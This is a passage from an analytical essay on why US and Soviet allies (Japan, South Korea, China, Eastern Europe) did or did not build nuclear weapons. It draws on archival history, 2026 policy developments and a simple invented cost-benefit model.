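The first part, finished in September 1968, found that a few plutonium bombs would be relatively easy to make. Japan's reactors at Tokai would leave about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year in their spent fuel, although international inspectors monitored it and Japan had no plant to extract it. The study's estimate for a first bomb was about six years and at least four test explosions. A usable force would be much harder to build because Japan had few engineers who could design missile guidance, and they would probably need at least eight years. A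 modest force would cost 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years (about $170 million a year at the exchange rate of the time). A small but high-performance force would cost 201.6 billion yen a year (about $560 million).

The second part, finished in January 1970, rejected a Japanese bomb mainly on strategic grounds, concluding that nuclear weapons would not make Japan safer. Half of Japan's population and its main industries lay along one coastal belt, so the country could not tolerate even one hydrogen bomb there. Japan faced two nuclear adversaries, whereas France, the obvious model, faced one and did not threaten its neighbours by arming. A Japanese bomb would alarm China and make both Washington and Moscow suspicious. Japan also had no diplomatic relations with China, let alone a hotline like the one Washington and Moscow had set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

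The authors advised against a bomb even though they feared that Chinese missiles able to reach the United States would weaken the American umbrella, as Soviet missiles had done in Europe. In terms of the earlier condition, they thought that N, the value of an arsenal to Japan, was low and that C, its cost, was high. If they were right, Japan should have stayed non-nuclear even with a fairly small p.

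The studies are weaker evidence of what the government would otherwise have done. After the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* revealed them in 1994, many people took them for secret research into a Japanese bomb. The official in charge later said that he had never intended to publish them, but Kishi doubts that they were secret. One author published the second part in a book in March 1970, and the Cabinet Research Office printed it in its own journal in May. The foreword to the first part also assumed that Japan would remain a non-nuclear state. Kishi concludes that the office wanted to win public support for a policy the government had already chosen.

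Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 and ratified it in June 1976, about a year after West Germany. Both countries had growing nuclear industries, and Japan did not want stricter inspections than Euratom's members would face. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, Foreign Minister Takeo Miki had discussed the problem during the negotiations with the American secretary of state, who hoped for an arrangement with Euratom that both Washington and Tokyo could accept. The delay also kept a legal route to the bomb open for six more years, but a government worried about its power industry would have had reason to wait anyway.

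### Nuclear-armed ships in Japanese ports

The third principle was hard to reconcile with American protection, since some of the American warships using Japanese ports might be carrying nuclear weapons. In April 1963, before Satō took office, Reischauer told the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ōhira, that the United States took "introduce" to mean placing or storing nuclear weapons on Japanese soil. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Ohira approved entry of nuclear-armed vessels in 1963* reports that Ōhira agreed that, under this definition, the word would not apply to weapons aboard ships in Japanese waters or ports. He admitted that Japanese officials had not used the word so narrowly in the past, but said that they would in future.

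The understanding stayed secret. In September 1964 the State Department wanted to know how many people in the Japanese government had heard of it, and Reischauer met Ōhira again. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents show U.S. pressed Japan in 1964 not to reverse* describes an American effort to hold Tokyo to the narrow reading. Three years later Satō announced his third principle, which seemed to most Japanese to cover ships. Japanese governments continued for decades to deny that the understanding existed.

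Satō's own requests depended on the narrow reading. In January 1965 he suggested to McNamara that the United States could strike China immediately from the sea. The Japan Times interprets this as possible tacit consent to nuclear weapons in Japanese territory. Secrecy let the government admit the ships without giving up the principle, but it also put the guarantee at risk. If voters had learned during a crisis that a visiting ship was carrying nuclear weapons, the government might have had to send the ship away when it was most needed.

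Satō faced a similar conflict after he left office, when he wanted to use his Nobel address to propose that the five nuclear powers promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A White House memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records that Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, explained to him in November 1974 why this was a bad idea. Such a promise would have ruled out an American nuclear response to a conventional attack on Japan.

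### Plutonium as insurance or as leverage

Japan went on to develop much of what Wakaizumi had recommended in 1964. It launches satellites on its own rockets and has facilities for enriching uranium and for separating plutonium from spent fuel. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France. International inspectors monitor its nuclear industry. None of this proves military intent. Japan has little fuel of its own, and the 1968 study recommended an enrichment industry partly because it forecast tighter supplies of enriched uranium.

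Whatever the motive, the result is nuclear latency. Matthew Fuhrmann, an American political scientist, argued in 2025 that a country can gain some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building a weapon, because its adversaries know that it could. In August 2026 he revisited the argument in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026), which gives three conditions that make success most likely. The country must be able to make weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, it must be able to reassure others that it is not bent on arming, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat to build or use a bomb believable. He still thinks Japan is particularly well placed, along with Germany and the Netherlands, and that American allies could direct such threats at China.

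Latency can also serve as insurance against the guarantor. Suppose that an ally that forgoes a bomb but can build one later keeps something worth L if the guarantee fails. The earlier condition then becomes

pG + S + (1 − p)L ≥ N − C

With the same invented numbers as before (N = 80, C = 30, G = 60, S = 8), an ally without latency needed a p of at least 70% to forgo the bomb. If L is 20, the threshold falls to 55%, so an ally with this insurance can accept a less reliable guarantor. But the same factories also make a bomb quicker and cheaper to build. If they reduce C from 30 to 24, the threshold goes back up to 70%. Latency can therefore make restraint easier or harder, and the theory does not determine which effect is larger.

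Japan would also need time to turn its latent capacity into a deterrent. Fuhrmann is right that everyone understands Japan could build a bomb quickly, but the 1968 study usefully distinguished a few bombs from a force that could survive an attack. If the United States abandoned it, Japan would need such a force, and China would have strong reason to act before the force was ready. Latency would therefore help most if American protection faded over years, and would help little if that protection failed in the middle of a war.

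It is harder to show that Japan has used latency as a bargaining tool with Washington. The best evidence is that Satō talked of a Japanese bomb in the winter of 1964–65 and received a nuclear promise two weeks later. His remarks clearly worried Reischauer, but they look more like thinking aloud than a threat, since Satō quickly added that Japan had no "imperialistic" ambitions and that the United States should not be worried. The promise also required little of Johnson, who might well have given it anyway. Latency probably makes American officials more attentive to Japan's fears, even when no one in Tokyo mentions it. It is safer to describe latency as insurance, because Wakaizumi recommended it in those terms at the start.

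### Why Japan did not build

Many people would say, more simply, that a country that had suffered Hiroshima and Nagasaki would never build a nuclear weapon. In a December 1967 poll, 60% of respondents did oppose Japanese nuclear weapons, while 14% favoured them. Thomas Hughes, in *Intelligence Note From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, told the American secretary of state that no responsible Japanese leader was prepared to argue openly for a change of policy. Opposition parties were quick to exploit the issue, and after Satō's visit to Washington in 1967 they accused the government of looking for a way to let nuclear weapons into Japan.

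Conservative leaders opposed nuclear weapons less firmly than the public did. In 1957 the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, Satō's elder brother, told a parliamentary committee that the constitution did not bar nuclear weapons "for defensive purposes" but that he had no intention of acquiring them, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Japan to the Department of State*. Hughes had heard that a few senior conservatives thought Japan might eventually have to get nuclear weapons. Others wanted to reduce the public's "nuclear allergy" in case Japan one day had to build its own weapons or let American ones in. Satō had said much the same to Reischauer about educating the public.

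Cost alone does little to explain why Japan did not build a bomb. Its fast-growing economy could have afforded a modest force at $170 million a year, and Satō believed that nuclear weapons were cheap. The vulnerability of Japan's cities and the likely reaction of its neighbours were better arguments against a bomb, and they would have applied with or without an American guarantee.

Public opposition probably did most to keep Japan non-nuclear, because proposing a weapons programme would have been very dangerous politically for any prime minister. The American guarantee also mattered. Wakaizumi, Yabe and Saeki all advised against a bomb on the assumption that the United States would deter China and the Soviet Union, and Satō cared enough about the promise to ask for it twice. Without it, conservatives who hoped to overcome the public's "nuclear allergy" would have had a much stronger case.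 The conversations of 1965 and 1967 show little sign of coercion, although Wakaizumi expected the United States to object strongly if Japan tried to acquire nuclear weapons. Japan had no weapons programme to stop, but the guarantee helped to keep leaders who were sometimes tempted from starting one. A few spoken assurances and a treaty seem to have been enough to do this.

### The 2026 review

The government of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi is now reconsidering how to apply the third principle, the ban on introducing nuclear weapons. It plans to revise the National Security Strategy and two related documents by the end of 2026. The current strategy, from 2022, says that Japan will keep to the Three Non-Nuclear Principles. Before she took office, Takaichi argued for revising the ban. In October she told parliament that the government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room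 for discussion" about the wording, according to a Nikkei article relayed by Xinhua in *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

In November the government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency while keeping the three principles, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The exception would draw on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister. Okada said that if Japan's security could not be ensured without a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide, at the risk of its political future, and explain itself to the public. A senior official told reporters on 10 November that the exception should be explicit, but left the wording to talks between the governing parties,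 according to a Kyodo News report cited in Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026).

The government had not adopted the exception by 4 December. It aimed to finish the revision on 18 December, according to Japanese reports relayed by Chinese state television in CCTV News' *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026). A panel of experts was expected to recommend keeping the principles, while noting that some people wanted to discuss the ban on introducing nuclear weapons. *Asahi Shimbun* has reported that the government may drop a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports. Even some members of the ruling party had doubts about dropping it, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The proposed exception has led to frequent protests.

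An exception limited to port calls would make public what Ōhira accepted in secret in 1963. It would also reduce the risk that a Japanese government would have to turn away an American ship in a crisis. The phrase "entry of nuclear weapons" could cover much more, including aircraft or storage on land, and the reports do not make clear how far the government means to go. In either case, the exception would tie Japan more closely to American weapons, as Yabe and Saeki recommended in 1967, without changing its promises not to possess or produce its own.

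## South Korea: a weapons programme stopped and a guarantee renegotiated

South Korea went further towards a bomb than Japan did. In the early 1970s its president, Park Chung-hee, secretly ordered work on nuclear weapons, even though the country had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted tens of thousands of American troops. The United States also had about 600 nuclear weapons there, according to Choi (2013) in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*.

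### How doubt led to a weapons programme

Under President Richard Nixon's doctrine of 1969, Asian allies would handle small conflicts and insurgencies themselves with American aid and training, as the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office explains in *Limited Retrenchment in East Asia*. In 1970 his administration decided to withdraw a division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there, and the division left the following year. A few years earlier, President Johnson had assured South Korean leaders that there would be no such reduction, according to Fox (2012) in *Northeast Asia Nuclear Dilemmas*. The State Department's official history, *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIX, Part 1*, says the withdrawal did "limited damage to bilateral goodwill". That seems to understate the damage, since South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, objected strongly and turned to nuclear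 weapons soon afterwards.

Park had other reasons for doubt. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill him in his residence, and two days later North Korea seized an American intelligence ship. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Washington responded cautiously each time. The historian Se Young Jang thinks Park feared that the United States would abandon South Korea if wider American interests required it (cited in Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*).

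Historians disagree on when the programme, known as Project 890, began. Choi dates the first secret discussions to 1972, while a CIA report put Park's authorisation in late 1974. Park's papers may not have survived his assassination in 1979, so much of the story comes from American documents and interviews with former officials.

A bomb required plutonium, which a reprocessing plant extracts from spent reactor fuel. South Korea could not reprocess American-supplied fuel without American consent. It approached American and Japanese companies in January 1972, met American opposition, and turned to France that May (Choi and Lee, 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). It also negotiated with Canada for reactors that ran on natural uranium rather than enriched American fuel. In April 1975 it signed a contract with a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, for a reprocessing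 plant.

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. According to a report prepared for Secretary of State Kissinger that November, Park had told Korean journalists he wanted atomic bombs by 1977. American analysts thought 1980 more realistic, and an intelligence study of January 1975 estimated that a bomb and missiles to carry it could take up to ten years.

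South Vietnam fell on 30 April 1975. In June Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea was honouring the NPT, but that if it lost the American nuclear umbrella, "we would have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves". He also claimed that South Korea already had the capability. Choi considers that an exaggeration and thinks Park was bargaining for a promise that American troops would stay.

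### How Washington stopped the French plant

The American government first approached South Korea's nuclear suppliers. At Washington's request, Canada dropped its plan to sell South Korea a research reactor similar to the one it had supplied to India, which had produced the plutonium for India's nuclear test in May 1974. Canada also required South Korea to ratify the NPT before it would sell the country a power reactor. South Korea had signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in April 1975, but its government still wanted the French plant.

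Kissinger hesitated over the next step. Two of his staff, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, had warned him in July that stopping the plant would leave "the basic incentives for ROK [Republic of Korea] nuclear weapons development" in place. They thought South Korea wanted a long-term nuclear guarantee that Washington could not provide. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* also warned that Congress would make normal nuclear trade with South Korea very difficult unless the administration took some protective measures. By late August Kissinger had agreed to let Ambassador Richard Sneider ask for cancellation.

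In the same month the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, met Park in Seoul. Choi reports that Schlesinger told Park a breach of the NPT would end the alliance. Schlesinger also said he expected no basic change in American troop levels until 1977. This matches the combination of threat and promise recommended in Gerzhoy's theory, but it did not stop the plant. Park replied that he would keep his treaty obligations, which conceded nothing because the NPT does not ban reprocessing under international inspection.

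Sneider's threat was more specific and concerned a loan that the American Export-Import Bank was due to make for a power reactor, Kori II. Congress was making the loan conditional on cancellation of the French plant. In the U.S. Embassy in Seoul's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing Plans* (1975), Sneider wrote that the first Korean reactions were disturbing enough for him to ask for new instructions before confronting Park in person. On 8 September he told the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, that South Korea was risking the loan and future American support for its nuclear power programme. Lho answered that the plant was for research and that cancelling it was "impossible". He also asked why Japan could reprocess fuel when it had not even ratified the NPT. Sneider admitted to Washington that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

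In October the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, pointed out to the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation. That was enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. Hahm called the point "devastating" and conceded that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. Later that month Lho formally refused to cancel.

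Kissinger's advisers thought Seoul was partly bluffing, and in November they recommended more pressure. They ruled out threatening the security relationship or existing contracts for reactor fuel. On 2 December Kissinger approved stronger opposition. Later that month, the State Department telegraphed the embassy to offer help with factories for making reactor fuel, and to ask whether South Korea was prepared to put the offer "at risk". The department was also willing to consider a concession that would let Park save face.

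Philip Habib, a former ambassador to Seoul who knew Park well, met him on 9 December. Choi, who had no record of the conversation, suspects that Habib threatened sanctions. According to Prime Minister Kim Jong-pil, Park recognised that going ahead would endanger relations with the United States.

Meanwhile, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was withholding his approval of the sale. He wanted American help with France's missiles, while the French atomic energy commission wanted to export. He preferred that South Korea cancel, which would spare him a fight with the sale's supporters at home. In December, the French company told a South Korean official that the delay was due to Giscard's doubts about the plant's peaceful purpose. Canada was also holding up its reactor deal. In January 1976, South Korea decided to end the reprocessing agreement, and Kissinger told the Canadian foreign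 minister that they had delivered "the knockout blow".

In Choi's earlier article, the episode ends later. He writes that in January Seoul agreed only to review the contract, and that in May the new defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, threatened to review American support for South Korea. If so, the administration had abandoned its November restraint within six months. The evidence for this threat is fairly weak, since Choi relies on an interview that a Korean magazine published in 1995. By mid-September, South Korea had told Sneider that the contract was cancelled. According to the CIA report, discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park suspended the whole weapons programme in December 1976.

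### Coercion, compensation and a missing supplier

Choi gives part of the credit to American firmness after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in the demilitarised zone on 18 August 1976. The officers had been supervising the trimming of a poplar tree. Three days later, American engineers cut the tree down, protected by South Korean special forces and with large forces standing by. Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, expressed regret. The episode may have made it easier for Park to give up the contract formally. But if Choi and Lee have the date right, his government had already decided to do so in January, so the episode cannot explain that decision.

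Their own explanation has more to do with France. They argue that Park expected to have to stop and delayed to get more out of Washington, until it became clear that Giscard would not deliver. Hahm's concession in October supports this account. But the delay gained Park little nuclear technology. American and South Korean officials met in February and June 1976 to discuss further nuclear assistance, but did not revise their cooperation agreement. The Ford administration also pushed for military aid in Congress and kept its troops in South Korea, though Park already had most of that protection. Under the rule proposed earlier, a threat to remove that protection counts as a penalty.

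Pressure and the loss of the supplier therefore did most to stop the plant, while compensation made stopping easier to accept. Washington's threat to the alliance was strong because South Korea could not have had a bomb before about 1980. If the alliance had ended in 1976, South Korea would have faced the North for years without the alliance or a bomb. The threat also confirmed the fear that had started the programme, so Lodal and Elliott were right that Washington could stop the plant without removing South Korea's reason for wanting it.

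### Carter's withdrawal plan

Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 election campaign to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. In 1977 his administration announced that the troops would leave within four or five years, though air units would stay. The plan was also to withdraw nuclear weapons along with the 2nd Infantry Division.

Park's government had just given up its plant. According to the CIA report, nuclear weapons work continued after 1976, and the Nautilus Institute attributes this partly to the planned troop withdrawal. Choi also says that Park tried to revive the project to restrain Carter, but finds no further attempt to obtain plutonium. South Korea may have continued research that would shorten a later programme while having no way to complete a bomb. The episode still shows how much the 1976 settlement depended on the troops. It is stronger evidence than the 1967 withdrawals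 from Germany for Lanoszka's view that allies judge a guarantee by the troops behind it.

Washington repaired the guarantee while the withdrawal plan was still in force. In July 1978 the two defence ministers stated in their annual communiqué that South Korea was under the American nuclear umbrella and would remain there. In November the allies set up the Combined Forces Command, led by an American general with a South Korean deputy. The general would have commanded most of the South Korean army in a war, so it would have been very hard for the United States to stay out of one. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to burning a bridge behind one's own army. Carter suspended the withdrawal in July 1979, when only a few thousand troops had left, after Congress and many of his own officers had objected and new intelligence had shown that the North Korean army was larger than previously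 thought.

The programme ended for good under Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power after Park's death. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan received Chun at the White House and told him that the United States had no plans to withdraw its ground troops. The next year Chun's government closed the institutes that had worked on nuclear weapons and missiles, according to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons Retrospect and Prospects* (Han, 2020). This may have been an exchange, but Chun also badly needed American recognition for his new government, which gave him reason to please Washington even without the assurance about troops.

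### From the 1991 withdrawal to the Washington Declaration

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from around the world. By the end of the year it had removed all its nuclear weapons from South Korea. The two Koreas then agreed not to make or host nuclear weapons, or to have plants for reprocessing or uranium enrichment. South Korea thus renounced the facilities that Park had wanted and that Japan was allowed to keep. North Korea broke the agreement and tested its first bomb in 2006.

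In January 2023, President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons, or ask the United States to redeploy its own there, if the North Korean threat worsened. Herzog and Sukin (2023), in *The Dueling Nuclear Nightmares Behind the South Korean President’s Alarming Comments*, interpreted his remarks mainly as a demand for assurance that South Korea could protect itself. Three months later, Yoon and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration.

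The United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before any use of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. It also promised more visible deployments, including a visit by a submarine armed with nuclear missiles, and joint planning on how South Korean conventional forces would support American nuclear operations. The two governments created the Nuclear Consultative Group for this work. In return, South Korea declared full confidence in the American guarantee and reaffirmed its obligations under the NPT and its civil nuclear agreement with the United States.

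This is the closest the South Korean case comes to an explicit exchange, but neither side gave up much. South Korea repeated promises that already bound it, and the American president kept sole authority over nuclear weapons. The talks gave Seoul a planning role similar to the one West Germany obtained in 1966, but Seoul got no say in the final decision and no bombs on its soil.

The group first met in July 2023 and held its sixth meeting in Seoul on 11 June 2026. Officials reviewed information sharing, crisis procedures, joint drills and public messaging, according to AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026). A week earlier, North Korea had shown its leader, Kim Jong-un, visiting a new plant for producing nuclear material. One estimate put the plant's capacity at about 160 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, on top of about 215 kilograms elsewhere.

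### Polls on a South Korean bomb

The Washington Declaration has not ended public interest in a national arsenal. In a December 2021 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of 1,500 South Koreans, 71% supported their country developing its own nuclear weapons. Given a choice, 67% preferred a South Korean arsenal and 9% preferred American weapons on South Korean soil. In 2025 the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, still found support at about three-quarters. A question that mentions no drawbacks probably makes the bomb look more attractive than it would be in practice, but Sukin (2021), in *Yongusil 103*, reports that support persists despite the likely consequences of going nuclear.

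South Korean support for a national nuclear weapons programme is usually attributed to doubts about the American guarantee. Sukin (2020), in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire*, tested a different explanation, that a very credible guarantee may frighten South Koreans because the United States might use nuclear weapons unnecessarily and leave them to suffer the consequences. Her survey experiment varied how credible the guarantee appeared to South Korean respondents, and she found that greater credibility raised their support for a national programme.

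The condition for forgoing a bomb did not allow for this, because in it a higher p could only help. Suppose that m is the chance that the guarantor starts or widens a nuclear war unnecessarily, and that E is the cost of such a war to the ally. The ally then forgoes the bomb if

pG + S − mE ≥ N − C

With the earlier invented numbers (N = 80, C = 30, G = 60, S = 8), an ally that puts p at 70% and m at zero is just willing to forgo the bomb, since both sides equal 50. If firmer American threats raise p to 80% but also raise m to 2%, and E is 500, the left side falls to 46 and the ally builds. The example assumes that an ally with its own bomb would escape the danger of American miscalculation, which is doubtful because a war between the United States and North Korea would reach South Korea even if it had its own bomb.

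Some ordinary polls also find more support for a bomb among South Koreans who trust the American commitment. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people with hawkish views may like both the alliance and nuclear weapons. Sukin's result concerns the public, however, whereas Park, the leader who began the weapons programme, thought American protection was too weak. Fear of abandonment and fear of being drawn into a nuclear war can exist in the same country. In a later survey by Sukin and Woohyeok Seo, summarised in the Peace Research Center Prague's *New publication*, South Koreans and other Asian respondents expressed both fears but strongly preferred that the United States stay involved.

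### Fewer exercises and a dispute over roles

On 16 August 2026 President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered his defence secretary to scale back joint exercises with South Korea. He called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful". In *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, Sohn and Lee (2026) discuss the order alongside guidelines that the Nuclear Consultative Group had agreed two years earlier. Under those guidelines, South Korea's part in an American nuclear operation consisted of exercises and training. South Korea therefore had reason to worry about the order, although it did not necessarily affect the nuclear drills.

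Vipin Narang, an American political scientist, had co-chaired the 2024 meeting as a Pentagon official. In a speech in Seoul on 24 July 2026, he argued that hoping to persuade North Korea to disarm was close to a delusion for now and that a South Korean bomb would bring long-term pain and risk. He called stronger American extended deterrence the "Goldilocks" choice between them. But he opposed bringing ground-based tactical weapons back to South Korea or copying NATO's nuclear sharing, because weapons based there might be hard to use in a war and would take resources from conventional missions. He preferred a nuclear cruise missile on American submarines.

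Sohn and Lee object that an option is not right merely because it lies between two others. They separate three decisions that Narang's scale combines: which weapons the United States assigns to Korea, where it keeps them, and who delivers them. The United States could assign submarine-launched missiles to Korea without needing bases there, but only Americans could fire them. Sohn and Lee ask why South Korean pilots should have no role in delivering American nuclear weapons when some NATO pilots do. They also worry about a gap in deterrence if North Korea uses a small nuclear weapon.

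They are right to separate the questions, but a delivery role would not remove the main doubt, because South Korean pilots, like German ones, could act only on an American president's orders. Sharing might still reassure Seoul by involving it more in planning. Narang has the better military case if bases in South Korea would be early targets, since a submarine at sea is much harder to find.

### Submarines and uranium enrichment

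At a summit in October 2025, Trump and President Lee Jae-myung agreed to pursue nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea. These would not carry nuclear weapons, but their reactors would need enriched uranium. The wider deal included $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. The two governments opened formal talks in Seoul on 2 June 2026, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026). South Korea wants to build the submarines at home with American fuel, and also wants American approval to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

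South Korean officials said the talks were based on building the submarines in South Korea, but on 14 June the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told the broadcaster KBS that Washington had not yet agreed to that, according to China.com's *韩国向美国求购低浓缩铀造核潜艇* (2026). Lee and Trump discussed the submarines again for about half an hour in September, along with enrichment, reprocessing and the transfer of wartime command from the American general to South Korea, according to Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (2026).

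On 6 November the South Korean arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the nuclear submarine project in 2027, launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s and deploy it later that decade. Two days later, *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reported that there was still no agreement on fuel. Seoul was seeking a fuel agreement, separate from its civil nuclear agreement, under the section of American law that covers military nuclear cooperation. Some South Korean experts expected the Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, to look harder at the risk of proliferation.

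American-supplied submarine fuel would be a side benefit (S in the condition) that South Korea would lose if it broke with Washington. An enrichment plant of its own, by contrast, would add to its nuclear latency, with the same mixed effect on restraint as in Japan. Ford's officials fought over a plant that could have produced 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, while Trump has backed civilian enrichment and reprocessing in principle.

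Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, said in June that a fuel agreement could take more than a year. He also warned that public calls for a South Korean bomb made the negotiations harder (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Such calls probably helped Yoon get the Washington Declaration in 2023, but they are less useful when Seoul has to convince Congress that it wants uranium only for submarines and power stations.

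## The Soviet Union's allies: China, Eastern Europe and North Korea

China and North Korea both had alliance treaties with the Soviet Union, and both built nuclear weapons. The Soviet allies in Eastern Europe did not, though Moscow's written promise to them was no firmer. Most of them had Soviet troops on their soil, and most relied on Moscow for reactors and fuel. Soviet control may therefore explain their restraint better than Soviet protection does.

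### China: the ally that wanted its own bomb

In the treaty of February 1950, China and the Soviet Union each promised to help the other "with all means at its disposal" if it was invaded. Shen and Xia (2012), drawing on Chinese and Russian archives in *Between Aid and Restriction*, interpret this phrase as a deliberate reference to nuclear weapons. During the negotiations, Stalin showed Mao Zedong a film of the first Soviet nuclear test to impress on him what the Soviet Union could offer its allies. Mao came away more determined that China should have its own bomb.

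In October 1954 Mao asked Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union already protected China and that the money would be better spent on the economy. This was much the same bargain that Washington offered its allies, and Mao turned it down. But Khrushchev was still competing for the leadership in Moscow and wanted Chinese support, so he offered a small research reactor. In January 1955 the Chinese leadership secretly approved a weapons programme. Chinese officials repeatedly told their Soviet advisers that they wanted material for a bomb, but Moscow did not respond.

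Moscow changed its policy in 1957. In June Khrushchev survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and he immediately sent an envoy to secure Mao's backing. In July China again asked for help with weapons, and Moscow agreed within weeks. In an agreement signed on 15 October, the Soviet Union promised to supply equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev agreed in return for Mao's support. They infer this mainly from the timing, but the inference is good because an earlier Soviet offer of missile training had followed Chinese help during the crises in Poland and Hungary. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China also publicly supported Soviet positions on disarmament and non-proliferation in return for nuclear help.

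Soviet help had limits. Moscow allowed its bomb specialists to lecture only on a design from 1951, and each could discuss only their own part of it. A Soviet general who was training Chinese missile crews asked how much he could tell them, and his superior told him not to answer their questions at all. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese missile programme, concluded that Moscow meant to stay well ahead of China.

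In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen (Quemoy), an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The United States backed Taiwan, so the shelling could have drawn the Soviet Union into a nuclear crisis it had not chosen. In September the Soviet Union issued two statements extending its nuclear umbrella to China, but Khrushchev complained to Mao that he had no idea what his ally would do from one day to the next. The two governments also quarrelled over an unexploded American Sidewinder missile that had landed in China. The Chinese kept it for months, then gave it to the Soviets without its guidance sensor.

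On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to China that it was suspending delivery of the model bomb, because news of the delivery could wreck its talks with Washington and London on a nuclear test ban. By one account, the model had already sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about six months. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left China, and only nine of the 30 nuclear industrial projects that Moscow had promised to help build were complete. China named its bomb project "596", after the year and month of the letter. Its first test, on 16 October 1964, alarmed Japan's leaders, among others.

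China would probably have sought the bomb even if the Soviet Union had been a perfectly reliable ally. Mao started the programme while Soviet help was increasing, more than three years before the quarrel over Taiwan. He also wanted status and the freedom to act over Taiwan without asking Moscow, neither of which a guarantor could supply. In June 1958 he told his military commanders that, without the bomb, "some people say you count for nothing". Soviet protection made it harder to act alone over Taiwan, because Khrushchev expected to be consulted about any crisis that might draw him in.

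The earlier condition for forgoing a bomb, pG + S ≥ N − C, shows why greater credibility would not have helped. With the same invented numbers (N = 80, C = 30, G = 60, S = 8), an ally certain of protection would forgo the bomb, because the left side is 68 and the right side is 50. If status and independence raise N to 120, the right side becomes 90, and the ally builds even when p is 100%. Soviet technical help lowered C, which raised the right side further. Moscow offered that help in 1957 in return for Mao's political support.

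Khrushchev made it harder for China to build a bomb when he stopped Soviet aid, but he acted too late to prevent it. Shen and Xia think the withdrawal slowed the programme and may have strengthened Mao's resolve. They also doubt that China could have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier aid. Aleksei Brezhnev, then a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the withdrawal a blunder that left Moscow without leverage. Washington had a much better chance of stopping South Korea's programme in 1975, because it acted before South Korea had a plant for extracting plutonium.

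### Soviet warheads in Eastern Europe

In the early 1960s Moscow supplied the armies of its Warsaw Pact allies in Eastern Europe with missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but kept the warheads itself. It later arranged for warhead storage sites closer to the front. Czechoslovakia agreed to three in 1965, and Poland agreed to three more in 1967 and paid to build them. Hungary had a depot, and East Germany had two for warheads intended for its own army, in addition to those for the large Soviet force there. Soviet troops guarded the warheads and would have released them to allied units only on orders from Moscow.

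The custody arrangements were close to those of NATO's nuclear sharing. The main difference was that NATO hosts could refuse the weapons, while Eastern European governments in practice could not. Canada stopped hosting American nuclear weapons in 1984 and Greece in 2001, and both stayed in NATO. Eastern European citizens did not know that the depots existed. In 1959 the Soviet army moved nuclear missiles into East Germany, apparently without telling even the East German leadership.

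Some allies did try to gain influence. In 1957 the Polish foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed a zone without nuclear weapons in Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states. The plan suited Soviet diplomacy because it would have kept nuclear weapons out of West Germany, but it would also have kept Soviet ones out of Poland. NATO governments rejected it. In July 1968 a Czechoslovak general, Václav Prchlík, publicly complained that Soviet officers ran the Warsaw Pact's command and that the allies had no real voice in it. Moscow protested and he lost his post. The next month Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia to end its political reforms, and stayed for more than two decades. Some historians think Soviet worries about the security of the unfinished depots contributed to the decision to invade.

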